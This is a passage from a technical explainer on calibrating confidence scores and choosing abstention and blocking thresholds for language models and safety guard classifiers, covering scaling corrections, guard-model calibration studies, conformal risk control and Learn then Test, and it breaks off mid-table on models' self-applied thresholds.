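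This limits how far a threshold can reduce the error rate. Suppose 400 questions have zero entropy and the model gets 60 of them wrong. A threshold on entropy must accept all 400 or none, because they have the same score. If the system answers any questions, its selective risk can't fall below 15% unless the model has a lower error rate on questions with higher entropy. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, and neither does drawing more samples if the model keeps repeating the same mistakes.

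### Probes on internal activations

Phillips and colleagues add a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations at the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer. If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe estimates

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

and learns the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ from questions that the model has already got right or wrong. It can give different scores to two questions that both have zero entropy. A second classifier of the same type combines the probe's output with the entropy score.

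The study tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA, the biomedical set BioASQ and a harder medical set. Of each 1,000, it used 700 for training, 150 for choosing thresholds and 150 for testing. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve for ranking wrong answers as riskier than right ones.

| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
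| Token likelihood | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Token likelihood + probe | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy + probe | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Probe alone | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Combining the probe with token likelihood works much better than using token likelihood alone. On TriviaQA, the combination almost matches semantic entropy without needing ten extra answers per question. Adding the probe to semantic entropy helps far less, and on the two medical sets it slightly lowers the average score. The effect also depends on the model. For Qwen3 4B on TriviaQA, where many wrong answers had zero entropy, the score rose from 0.84 to 0.91, but for Llama 3.2 3B it fell from 0.88 to 0.86.

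Phillips and colleagues also set thresholds for target error rates between 5% and 30%, then measured how far the actual rates were from the targets. With semantic entropy alone, the average gap on TriviaQA was 8.4 percentage points, and adding the probe reduced it to 5.3. On BioASQ, the probe increased the gap from 10.9 to 15.6 points, mostly because of Qwen3 4B. Semantic entropy misses errors that a model makes consistently, and the probe does not reliably fix that problem.

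One likely reason is that the combining classifier was trained on the same 700 questions as the probe. A probe looks more accurate on questions it was trained on, so the classifier may give it too much weight. Probes also need labelled answers from the model and access to its activations. Companies that sell a model through an interface rarely give that access.

### Correcting the scores

Three standard methods turn a raw score into a better probability with the help of a calibration set, labelled data kept apart from training. Let $z$ be the logit for "unsafe" minus the logit for "safe", so that the first section's formula for the probability of harm becomes $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Temperature scaling divides $z$ by a single number $T$:

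$$p_T = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}$$

Developers choose the $T$ that assigns the highest probability to the true labels in the calibration set. A $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 50%, which corrects overconfidence, and a $T$ below 1 pushes scores towards 0% or 100%.

Dividing by a positive number can't change which of two scores is higher. Take a filter that ranks four requests badly:

| Request | $z$ | Raw score | Score at $T = 3$ |
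|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 6 | 99.8% | 88% |
| Harmful | 3 | 95% | 73% |
| Harmful | −3 | 5% | 27% |
| Harmless | −6 | 0.2% | 12% |

The scaled scores are less extreme, but their order is the same. Each harmful request still scores above one harmless request and below the other, so the area under the ROC curve is 0.5 both before and after scaling. The best-fitting $T$ for these four requests is infinitely large and gives each a score of 50%, which is no more useful than the constant filter in the first section.

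At a threshold of 50%, temperature scaling changes no decisions, because $z/T$ has the same sign as $z$. At other thresholds it can change many. With a threshold of 10%, the filter blocks two of the four requests on their raw scores and all four on their scaled scores. An operator who corrects an overconfident filter and keeps a low threshold should therefore expect more blocking. If the correction is right, the relative harm of wrongly allowing and wrongly blocking requests justifies the extra blocks, because the raw scores near zero understated the risk.

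Temperature scaling also can't correct a filter that leans to one side, since a score above 50% stays above 50% at any $T$. Platt scaling adds a constant that can move all the scores up or down:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

John Platt introduced Platt scaling in 1999 for an older kind of classifier, the support vector machine. He replaced the labels 1 and 0 with the targets $(N_+ + 1)/(N_+ + 2)$ and $1/(N_- + 2)$ to avoid extreme results on small calibration sets, where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of harmful and harmless cases.

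Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. It finds the function $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \bigl(y_i - g(s_i)\bigr)^2 \quad\text{such that } g \text{ never decreases as the score } s \text{ rises}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a harmless one. In practice, an algorithm sorts the cases by score and averages neighbouring groups wherever a lower-scoring group turns out to be more harmful than the one above it. The result is a staircase. It can follow distortions that Platt's curve can't, but it needs more data.

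The filter from the first section, which gave 0.9 to three harmful requests and 0.6 to seven harmless ones, shows the difference:

| Correction | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Blocked at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | All ten |
| Temperature scaling ($T$ ≈ 1.9) | 0.76 | 0.55 | All ten |
| Platt scaling | 0.80 | 0.11 | The three harmful ones |
| Isotonic regression | 1.00 | 0.00 | The three harmful ones |

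Isotonic regression outputs probabilities of 0 and 1 after only ten cases, which shows how easily it overfits. Platt scaling and isotonic regression succeed here because the ranking was already perfect. Neither can reverse the order of two requests, provided $a$ is positive in Platt scaling, although isotonic regression can give them equal scores.

### Which estimate is the best to correct?

Corrections can repair calibration but not ranking, so a developer should usually start from the estimate that ranks best, even if its raw values are poorly calibrated. Hu compared three estimates on the same items. The ranking measure below is the area under the risk–coverage curve, which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

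| Model | Calibration error: token, raw | Token, after scaling | Stated | Ranking: token | Stated | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.126 | 0.038 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.168 | 0.037 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.195 | 0.051 | 0.086 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.190 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.197 | 0.035 | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.232 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.127 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0.246 | 0.305 | 0.304 |
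| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.368 | 0.118 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

For all six models, stated confidence was better calibrated than raw token probability, but token probability was better at ranking errors. After temperature scaling, token probability was also better calibrated for every model except OLMo 2. Hu did not apply a correction to stated confidence, which might have narrowed the gap. All six models were overconfident, with fitted temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0.

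Correcting a model's confidence estimates can leave large problems in place, as with OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. OLMo 2 had one of the lowest raw calibration errors, yet sending the least confident half of its decisions to a reviewer would only cut the error rate on the rest from 32% to 25%, compared with 17% to 8% for Gemma 2. Llama 3.1 flagged 85% of harmless items, and at a 50% threshold it flags just as many after temperature scaling. Because its errors are mostly in one direction, Platt scaling would be the more natural correction to try.

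A developer who can see only a model's text can't use token probabilities or probes, but can still use stated confidence and agreement among samples. Phillips and colleagues also calculated semantic entropy from text alone, by counting the answers in each group instead of using the answering model's probabilities. Access varies even within one company. Hu could read token probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini but not from GPT-5.4 mini.

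For yes-or-no judgements, Hu's results favour stated confidence, which takes one answer instead of five. Sampling may do worse partly because only three, four or five of the five answers can agree, so many judgements get the same confidence score. Sampling may do better on open questions, which allow more varied answers, but Phillips and colleagues did not compare it with stated confidence. A developer who has labelled answers can adjust either estimate with Platt scaling or isotonic regression.

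### How well calibrated are guard models?

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 datasets of prompts and responses. Average calibration error ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the first Llama Guard) on standard prompts, and from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% (a HarmBench classifier) on responses. Most of the guards were overconfident, and for several, most scores implied at least 90% confidence.

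The error varied widely with the type of input:

| Input | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest prompts | 13.9% | 5.0% |
| Real user prompts (ToxicChat) | 14.5% | 19.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation prompts | 13.9% | 33.8% |
| Jailbreak prompts | 46.2% | 34.9% |
| Responses to jailbreak prompts | 20.8% | 13.1% |

WildGuard classified the jailbreak prompts well despite its large calibration error on them. Its calibration error on responses also varied with the model that wrote them. It was 9.2% for Qwen and 37.3% for Koala, though each group had only about 60 responses. Some of the variation between datasets comes from what they contain. Two of the prompt sets have only harmful prompts, and even a perfectly calibrated guard would show some error on them, because all of the prompts it rightly scored at 80% would be harmful, rather than 80% of them.

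Liu and colleagues also reported false positive and false negative rates for the three Llama Guard versions, which mostly erred by missing harmful content. On ToxicChat, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 5.0% of harmless prompts and missed 50.0% of harmful ones. On WildGuardMix prompts, the figures were 4.4% and 34.9%. The pattern reversed on HarmBench responses, where Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 35.3% of harmless responses and missed 3.7% of harmful ones. The same guard can therefore be too lenient on prompts and too strict on responses.

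One problem is that the guards react to cues other than the text they are supposed to judge. When Liu and colleagues replaced every response with a blank, Llama Guard 3 gave an average 63% probability of "safe" after safe prompts but only 16% after unsafe ones. A blank response is harmless in both cases, so the guard was largely scoring the prompt. For the same reason, a guard could block a model's reply even when the model correctly declines a harmful request.

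Corrections helped these guards only modestly. A temperature fitted on XSTest lowered the first Llama Guard's error on WildGuardMix prompts from 28.6% to 26.0%. Fitting the temperature on 100 examples from WildGuardMix itself lowered the error to 19.9%. Hu's much larger improvements, by factors of 2.8 to 6.0, also came from fitting and testing on items from the same pool.

Contextual calibration needs no labelled data. It divides each label's probability by the probability that the guard gives that label for a blank input, then rescales the results to sum to one. This is the same as adding a constant to $z$. The method slightly reduced the average error on prompts for five of six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard rates a blank prompt 99.5% safe, so the correction would raise a request's estimated probability of harm from 5% to about 91%. That suits a dataset in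 which everything is harmful, but it would make a filter block far too much ordinary traffic.

Later work mostly confirms the 2024 findings, with some improvement. In Hu's test of four guards, Llama Guard 3 had a calibration error of 15.5% and again erred towards leniency, flagging 4.8% of harmless items and missing 34.5% of harmful ones. Aegis and WildGuard had errors of 7.6% and 9.2%, but their training data overlapped with one of the test sets. The guards' average error was about 13% on data without overlap, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models.

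*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, which estimates how likely the whole text would be if it were unsafe and how likely if it were safe, and uses the difference between the two log-probabilities as $z$. Because every token counts towards the score, one alarming phrase should have less influence. LLaDA-Guard's average calibration error was 8.75%, against 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, a recent conventional guard. It also correctly passed 88% of harmless prompts that look dangerous, against 80% for the largest Qwen3Guard and 77% for WildGuard. LLaDA-Guard's developers ran these tests themselves. Qwen3Guard still ranked harmful content slightly better, so a well-fitted correction to its scores might remove much of LLaDA-Guard's advantage in calibration.

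In the same tests, the guard ShieldGemma 2B ranked one set of responses much better than it classified them. It scored 91 out of 100 for ranking (the area under the precision–recall curve), but at a threshold of 50% it scored only 26 out of 100 on F1, which combines precision with the share of harmful responses caught. With ranking that good and an F1 that low, it must have missed most of the harmful responses. A lower threshold would catch many of them without retraining, but finding the right one requires labelled data.

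## How is a threshold chosen from data, and what can be guaranteed?

Most developers try every candidate threshold on labelled validation data and keep the best. For a system that can abstain, the best threshold is usually the one that lets it answer the most questions while keeping the error rate among its answers within a target, such as 5%. The error rate measured at the chosen threshold tends to be lower than the rate on new data, because this selection favours thresholds whose measured error rate is low by chance.

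If a system's true error rate at some threshold is 8%, it still has about an 18% chance of making five or fewer errors in a test on 100 answers, and so appearing to meet a 5% target. A developer who tests only that threshold runs this risk once. The risk grows when a developer tests dozens of thresholds and keeps the loosest one that passes. This creates selection bias, because many unsafe thresholds have a chance to pass, and a loose one that passes by luck is chosen over a stricter one that does meet the target.

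Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, measured how often the loosest threshold that meets a target error rate on calibration data misses it on test data. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CoQA (conversational questions about a passage) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions), with a 15% target and 100 random splits into calibration and test data. The threshold missed the target in 61% to 72% of splits, whereas one with a true error rate of exactly 15% would miss it in about half. The misses were mostly small, with average error rates between 16.1% and 17.0%.

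A fresh labelled set gives an unbiased estimate of how the chosen threshold performs. But if that threshold fails and the developer tries others on the same set, the selection bias returns. The alternative is to build a safety margin into the choice of threshold.

### A confidence bound that allows for the search

The method in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) lets a developer choose a target error rate $r^*$ and a small probability $\delta$ of exceeding it. It needs a trained classifier and a confidence score that ranks the classifier's answers, but the score doesn't have to be calibrated.

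1. Sort the $m$ labelled cases by confidence and put the threshold in the middle.
2. Count the cases above the threshold ($s$) and the errors among them ($k$).
3. Calculate an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate.
4. If $b$ is below $r^*$, try a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Halve the remaining range each time, which takes about $\log_2 m$ steps.

The bound is the solution of

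$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{s}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{s-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m\rceil}$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ errors or fewer if the true error rate were $b$. The method divides $\delta$ by the number of steps because each step is another chance for an unsafe threshold to pass by luck. With 5,000 cases there are 13 steps.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on image classifiers with $\delta$ = 0.1%, using the highest class probability as the confidence score. "Top-5" counts an answer as right if the true label is among the classifier's five best guesses.

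| Images | Coverage at a 2% target | Coverage at a 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, top-1 (ResNet-50) | 25.9% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet, top-5 (ResNet-50) | 59.4% | 88.5% |

No error rate on the test images exceeded its bound. With the same 2% error guarantee, the CIFAR-10 classifier could label most images, but the CIFAR-100 classifier could label only about one in five. If the score is poor enough at separating errors from correct answers, the method can only return a bound well above the target.

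### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control allows more coverage but gives a weaker guarantee, which limits the expected loss on the next case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation averages over the calibration data as well as the new case, so a particular calibration set can still produce a bad threshold.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict threshold $\lambda$ for which

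$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

Here $n$ is the number of calibration cases, $\hat R(\lambda)$ is their average loss at threshold $\lambda$, $\alpha$ is the target, and $B$ is the largest possible loss (in the cost rules above, $B$ was the cost of a needless block). The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable. The loss must also never rise as the threshold gets stricter, and the strictest setting must meet the target.

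To see why the rule works, suppose the developer knew the new case's label. They could then pick the least strict threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. Exchangeability makes the new case equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss at that threshold is also at most $\alpha$. Because the developer doesn't know the new case's loss, the rule uses the largest possible loss, $B$, instead. This makes the threshold at least as strict as the hypothetical one, and since a stricter threshold never raises the loss, the expected loss is still at most $\alpha$.

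Suppose the pharmacy has 99 calibration questions. The loss is 1 if the chatbot answers wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains, and the target is 5%. With $k$ wrong answers, the rule requires $(k+1)/100 \le 0.05$, so it allows at most four.

A 95%-confidence binomial bound is stricter. For a single threshold chosen in advance, the test passes only if so few wrong answers would have at most a 5% chance of occurring when the true error rate is 5%. That chance is 3.9% for one or none and 12.2% for two or fewer, so the bound allows at most one wrong answer.

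To see what this does to coverage, rank the 99 questions from most to least confident, and suppose the first five wrong answers are in places 40, 58, 70, 79 and 86. The conformal rule stops just before the fifth wrong answer and the binomial rule just before the second. (The binomial rule can move down the ranking like this without a further correction, for reasons explained below.)

| | Expected-loss rule | 95%-confidence rule |
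|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers allowed | 4 | 1 |
| Questions answered in the example | 85 of 99 | 57 of 99 |
| True loss, averaged over calibration sets | 5% | 2% |
| Calibration sets that lead to a true loss above 5% | 44% | 3.9% |

The last two rows are exact if no two questions have the same score and the model makes enough mistakes for the limit to matter. Under the conformal rule, the true loss averages the full 5% allowed, but nearly half of calibration sets produce a threshold with a true loss above 5%, and one in 20 produces a true loss above 9%. The binomial rule makes such thresholds rare, but answers 28 fewer questions in this example.

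The stronger guarantee also needs more data. Even if the chatbot makes no mistakes, the conformal rule needs at least 19 calibration questions to meet a 5% target, and the binomial rule needs at least 59.

Angelopoulos and colleagues' experiments show the same spread. They set a segmentation model to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels in gut images, calibrating on 1,000 images and testing on 781. Over 1,000 random splits, the average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits had a miss rate above 10%. Some of that variation comes from the limited number of test images rather than the threshold.

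The same method can enforce a limit on missed harm, such as letting through at most 5% of harmful requests. The operator calibrates on harmful requests alone and counts a loss of 1 for each one the filter allows. With 99 harmful requests, the operator picks the threshold that blocks the least while letting through at most four. The guarantee doesn't cover harmless requests, and a filter that ranks requests badly will meet the limit by blocking a large share of the harmless ones.

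*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a way to improve any valid rule of this kind while still assuming only exchangeability, so the standard formula may be stricter than necessary.

### Learn then Test

For each candidate threshold, *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that the threshold is unsafe, meaning that its true risk is above $\alpha$. The developer certifies the threshold only if they can reject that hypothesis using the calibration data. The loss doesn't have to fall steadily as the threshold tightens, but the calibration cases must be independent draws from the same distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

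Each threshold gets a p-value, the probability of a result at least this good if the threshold were only just unsafe. For losses of 0 or 1, the binomial calculation above gives it exactly. For losses anywhere between 0 and 1, the paper combines two inequalities:

$$p = \min\Bigl(e^{-n\,h(\min(\hat R,\alpha),\,\alpha)},\;\; e\cdot P\bigl(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le \lceil n\hat R\rceil\bigr)\Bigr)$$

where $\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of losses in $n$ cases if each has probability $\alpha$, and $h(a,b) = a\log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. This generality has a price. In the 99-question case, the formula gives one wrong answer a p-value of 8.8%, so it would allow none.

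The next step corrects for testing many thresholds. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds and $\delta$ = 5%, each needs a p-value of 0.5% or less to be certified. Even zero wrong answers in 99 questions gives a p-value of 0.6%, so the pharmacy could not certify any of them.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids that loss. The developer orders the thresholds before looking at the data, usually from strictest to loosest, then tests each at the full $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. The developer can certify an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the sequence passes its test, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The guarantee depends on that one test, so the binomial rule could move down the ranking of 99 questions without a correction for multiple tests.

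With probability at least $1-\delta$, all certified thresholds are safe simultaneously. The developer can therefore choose any of them without weakening the guarantee, even by sweeping them on the same calibration data to find the one that performs best.

### Why the error rate among answers is harder to control

The loss in the pharmacy example counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the chatbot declined. Users see only the answers. If the chatbot answers one question in four, a 5% loss over all questions means that 20% of its answers are wrong. Selective risk measures the share of answers that are wrong, but both the number of wrong answers and the total number of answers change with the threshold.

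Because of this, selective risk can rise as the threshold tightens. If a system gives 50 answers and one is wrong, its selective risk is 2%. If a stricter threshold removes ten correct answers, the risk rises to 2.5%. If the answer with the highest confidence is wrong, the strictest threshold that still allows an answer has a measured risk of 100%.

Linear Expectation Constraints (LEC) avoids the ratio in selective risk by giving each question a score. A wrong answer scores $1-\alpha$, a correct answer scores $-\alpha$ and an abstention scores 0. Selective risk is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the expected score is zero or less. At a 5% target, each wrong answer adds 0.95 and each correct one subtracts 0.05, so the system needs at least 19 correct answers for every wrong one. The total can still rise or fall as the threshold tightens, because dropping a correct answer raises it and dropping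 a wrong one lowers it.

The standard conformal rule gives no guarantee for losses of this type. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. Their fix replaces each case's loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but makes the threshold extremely cautious. When Lin and Dong tried it with a 15% target, the models answered 12.8% of CoQA questions and 18.9% of MedMCQA questions.

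Two papers examine milder conditions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the original proof needs a steadily falling loss only to establish stability, which means the chosen threshold's loss doesn't get worse when one case is removed from the data. Other rules that are stable enough can therefore have a guarantee. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) considers a fixed list of candidate thresholds and finds that the method still works well if the calibration set is large relative to the list.

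### Stability-compensated calibration

In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a case where LEC misses its target. With 25 calibration cases and a target of 20%, the error rate among answers is 20.8% by exact calculation. The excess is small, but it proves that LEC has no general guarantee.

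Their own method starts from a strict threshold certified as safe on a separate set of labelled data. Its safety margin is the share of questions answered multiplied by the gap between the target error rate $\alpha$ and the error rate on those answers. If the system answers 60% of questions with 10% errors and the target is 20%, the margin is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The system may then accept a limited number of less confident answers. In the worst case they are all wrong, and each reduces the margin by $(1-\alpha)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of calibration questions. With 999 calibration questions, a margin of 0.06 allows at most 0.06 × 1,000/0.8 = 75 of these answers, before a small correction. Within that limit, the method picks the loosest threshold that looks safe on the calibration data.

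Wang and colleagues tested four Qwen models on CommonsenseQA, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and TriviaQA, with 100 random splits. The table shows some of their results for a 20% target, using the less conservative of their two versions. Each cell gives the share of questions answered, then the error rate among those answers.

| Dataset and model | Starting threshold | After extension | LEC |
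|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 67.3% / 5.4% | 77.5% / 7.8% | 100.0% / 16.0% |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3 8B | 84.5% / 3.6% | 97.7% / 8.3% | 99.8% / 9.3% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 32B | 37.2% / 9.9% | 39.0% / 10.4% | 63.8% / 20.2% |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3 8B | 5.8% / 10.5% | 5.8% / 10.5% | 37.0% / 20.2% |

The method kept errors well below the target in all four rows, often through unnecessary caution. On CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5 32B could answer nearly every question with a 16% error rate, so the system did not need to decline 22% of them. Much of that caution came from starting with the threshold that had the largest margin. When Wang and colleagues chose the loosest threshold they could certify, the same model answered 99.97% of the questions. On TriviaQA, the margins were small, so the method added few or no answers.

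Versions of Learn then Test allowed more questions to be answered than stability compensation did in 51 of 60 comparisons, tied in three and allowed fewer in six. Their guarantee also applies to the particular threshold in use, while stability compensation limits the error rate only on average over final calibration sets. The new method settles a theoretical question, but these results give developers little reason to prefer it.

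### Asymptotic risk calibration

Lin and Dong use the same score as LEC but require the total to look safe at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. This is meant to exclude thresholds that pass only because of a lucky run of correct answers. They claim a guarantee only as the size of the calibration set approaches infinity. The table shows their results at a target error rate of 15%, averaged over both models. "Missed" is the share of splits in which the test error rate exceeded the target.

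| Method | CoQA: answered | Error | Missed | MedMCQA: answered | Error | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest threshold that passes | 58.6% | 16.4% | 64% | 64.3% | 16.7% | 69% |
| LEC | 49.5% | 14.8% | 26% | 62.0% | 14.6% | 19% |
| Asymptotic calibration | 46.2% | 14.3% | 13% | 58.7% | 13.8% | 8% |
| Exact binomial bound | 39.1% | 12.4% | 3% | 51.4% | 11.8% | 2% |

Asymptotic calibration answers about 7 percentage points more questions than the binomial bound, but it misses the target several times as often. It also depends on a large calibration set. On CoQA, reducing the set from 1,500 questions to 100 raised the share of splits that missed the target from 12% to 26% and lowered the share of questions answered from 48% to 31%. At a 5% target, the method found no usable threshold in 16% of CoQA splits and 22% of MedMCQA splits.

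The figures for asymptotic calibration call for caution, because the published rule is very unlikely to have produced them. At a 15% target, the rule requires a total of about −0.85 or lower at every threshold, including the strictest, but a single correct answer contributes only −0.15. The system would therefore never answer anything unless at least six answers tied for the highest confidence. A test of the method's parts also gave an odd result. Without the condition on stricter thresholds, the rule is almost identical to LEC, yet the paper reports that this version missed the target in 65% of CoQA splits, compared with 26% for LEC. The rows for the simple sweep and the binomial bound don't depend on this rule, and they match theory.

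### An average can hide a badly served group

Suppose a chatbot gets 3% of 900 easy questions wrong and 23% of 100 hard ones. It makes 27 + 23 = 50 errors in 1,000 answers, so it exactly meets a 5% error target, even though people who ask hard questions get a wrong answer nearly a quarter of the time.

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, looked for this effect in Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on ARC-Challenge. They set a target error rate of 10% with 95% confidence and sorted the questions into easy, medium and hard by the model's own confidence. With one threshold for all questions, the average error rate was between 5.4% and 7.0%, but the highest group error rate exceeded 10% in 70% to 96% of trials across ordinary test sets and ones with extra hard questions.

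A single threshold can also fail overall when the mix of groups changes. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half the questions were hard. The overall error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With a separate threshold for each group, it exceeded 10% in no trials for Qwen or Llama and in 11% for Gemma. The test could have exaggerated the problem because the groups were based on the same score as the threshold. But when the groups were based on another model's confidence, a single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials.

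Even when the mix did not change, the single threshold missed the overall target in 9% to 11% of trials, although the method was supposed to limit misses to 5%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set of about 586 questions, but selection bias is a more likely cause. They call this baseline conformal risk control, but it calculates a binomial bound at each of 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest threshold that passes, without correcting for testing so many. The test sets were also small enough for some safe thresholds to exceed the limit by chance.

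Their own method sets a threshold for each group and for the broader groups that contain it, dividing $\delta$ among them so that all the guarantees hold simultaneously. The system first checks a question against the threshold for its narrowest group. If the question fails, or if that group had too little data to set a threshold, the system tries the next broader group. The default version has a slightly weaker guarantee than the version that uses separate calibration data for each level.

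| Model | Answered with one threshold | Answered with group thresholds | Trials above 10%, one threshold | Trials above 10%, group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9.4% | 3.0% |

Most of this improvement comes from answering fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues tightened the single threshold until the model answered the same share of questions as with the group method, the worst-served group was protected about as well in five of six comparisons. For Qwen, the worst group exceeded the target in 1.0% of trials with either method. The group method's advantage is that it finds a safe level of caution by itself, whereas the single threshold had to be set to match the group method's coverage.

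Each group also needs enough labelled data. Showing with 95% confidence that a single group's error rate is at most 10% takes at least 29 answers, all correct. If five groups split the remaining 5% chance of a false guarantee equally, each needs at least 44. Groups with few labelled questions are therefore the hardest to protect, and a group with a strict threshold may get few wrong answers mainly because it gets few answers at all.

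### Meeting the target by hardly ever answering

A system that never answers makes no errors, so it satisfies any error limit. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options per question, Qwen and Gemma had error rates above 56% when they answered everything. No threshold could be certified to meet a 10% error limit, so both models abstained on every question. Heavy abstention also improves the measure of excess error in the worst-served group, because that measure counts only groups that receive answers.

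Errors in the calibration labels also make a system answer fewer questions. When Salem and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels at random, the share of questions that Qwen answered with one threshold fell from 85% to 57%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 8.5%. Qwen still met the target and its error rate fell, so anyone tracking only the error rate would have seen an improvement.

A developer can prevent this by setting a target for abstention as well, since Learn then Test can control several risks at once. MAPIE's *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, a worked example from a Python library, does this for a simulated judge that labels answers as hallucinated (made up) or not. The judge has two thresholds and abstains on scores between them. With 90% confidence, at least 80% of its "hallucinated" labels and 85% of its "not hallucinated" labels must be correct, and it may abstain on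 at most 20% of answers. If no pair of thresholds meets all three targets, the developer learns that the judge isn't good enough, instead of deploying one that abstains on nearly everything. (Keeping a minimum coverage when the data shift, or updating thresholds as new labels arrive, takes further methods.)

In this example, three pairs of thresholds passed. The best pair abstained on 7.7% of the test answers, and 88.0% of its "hallucinated" labels were correct. A simple sweep chose thresholds that never abstained, and 81.6% of its "hallucinated" labels were correct, so it also met the target. The guarantee required the developer to review about one answer in 13, but it raised the margin above the target from less than 2 points to 8.

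## Can language models apply a threshold to their own confidence?

In the methods described so far, a developer compares a model's confidence estimate with a threshold. A model could also make the comparison itself and abstain when it is unsure. In experiments, models abstain more often when they are less confident and when a prompt tells them to require more confidence. But the switch from answering to abstaining is gradual, and it can happen tens of percentage points away from the threshold in the prompt.

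### Abstaining without a stated threshold

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four phases. The researchers took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and gave each one four possible answers. They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek 671B, Qwen 80B and Gemma 3 27B, all from 2024 or 2025. The prompts asked for a single number with no reasoning, so the results may not hold for newer models that reason before they answer.

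In phase 1, the models had to choose one of four answers. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen answer and corrected it by temperature scaling. In phase 2, they repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. They warned in the prompt that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was better to be safe than sorry, although every question had one.

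They then fitted a curve to each model's choices. Without its adjustment for question difficulty, the curve is

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(T-C)/\tau}}$$

Here $C$ is the model's confidence in phase 1, and $T$ is its implicit threshold, the confidence at which it abstains half the time. The policy temperature $\tau$ measures how gradually the model switches from abstaining to answering as its confidence rises. It is unrelated to the temperature in temperature scaling. If $\tau$ were close to zero, the model would always abstain below $T$ and always answer above it. GPT-4o's $\tau$ was 20 percentage points, so by this curve it abstains 27% of the time when its confidence is 20 points above its threshold.

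| Model | Right in phase 1 | Right in phase 2 | Wrong in phase 2 | Abstained | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 13.8% | 4.2% | 82.0% | 74.2% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 40.1% | 16.1% | 43.8% | 67.5% |
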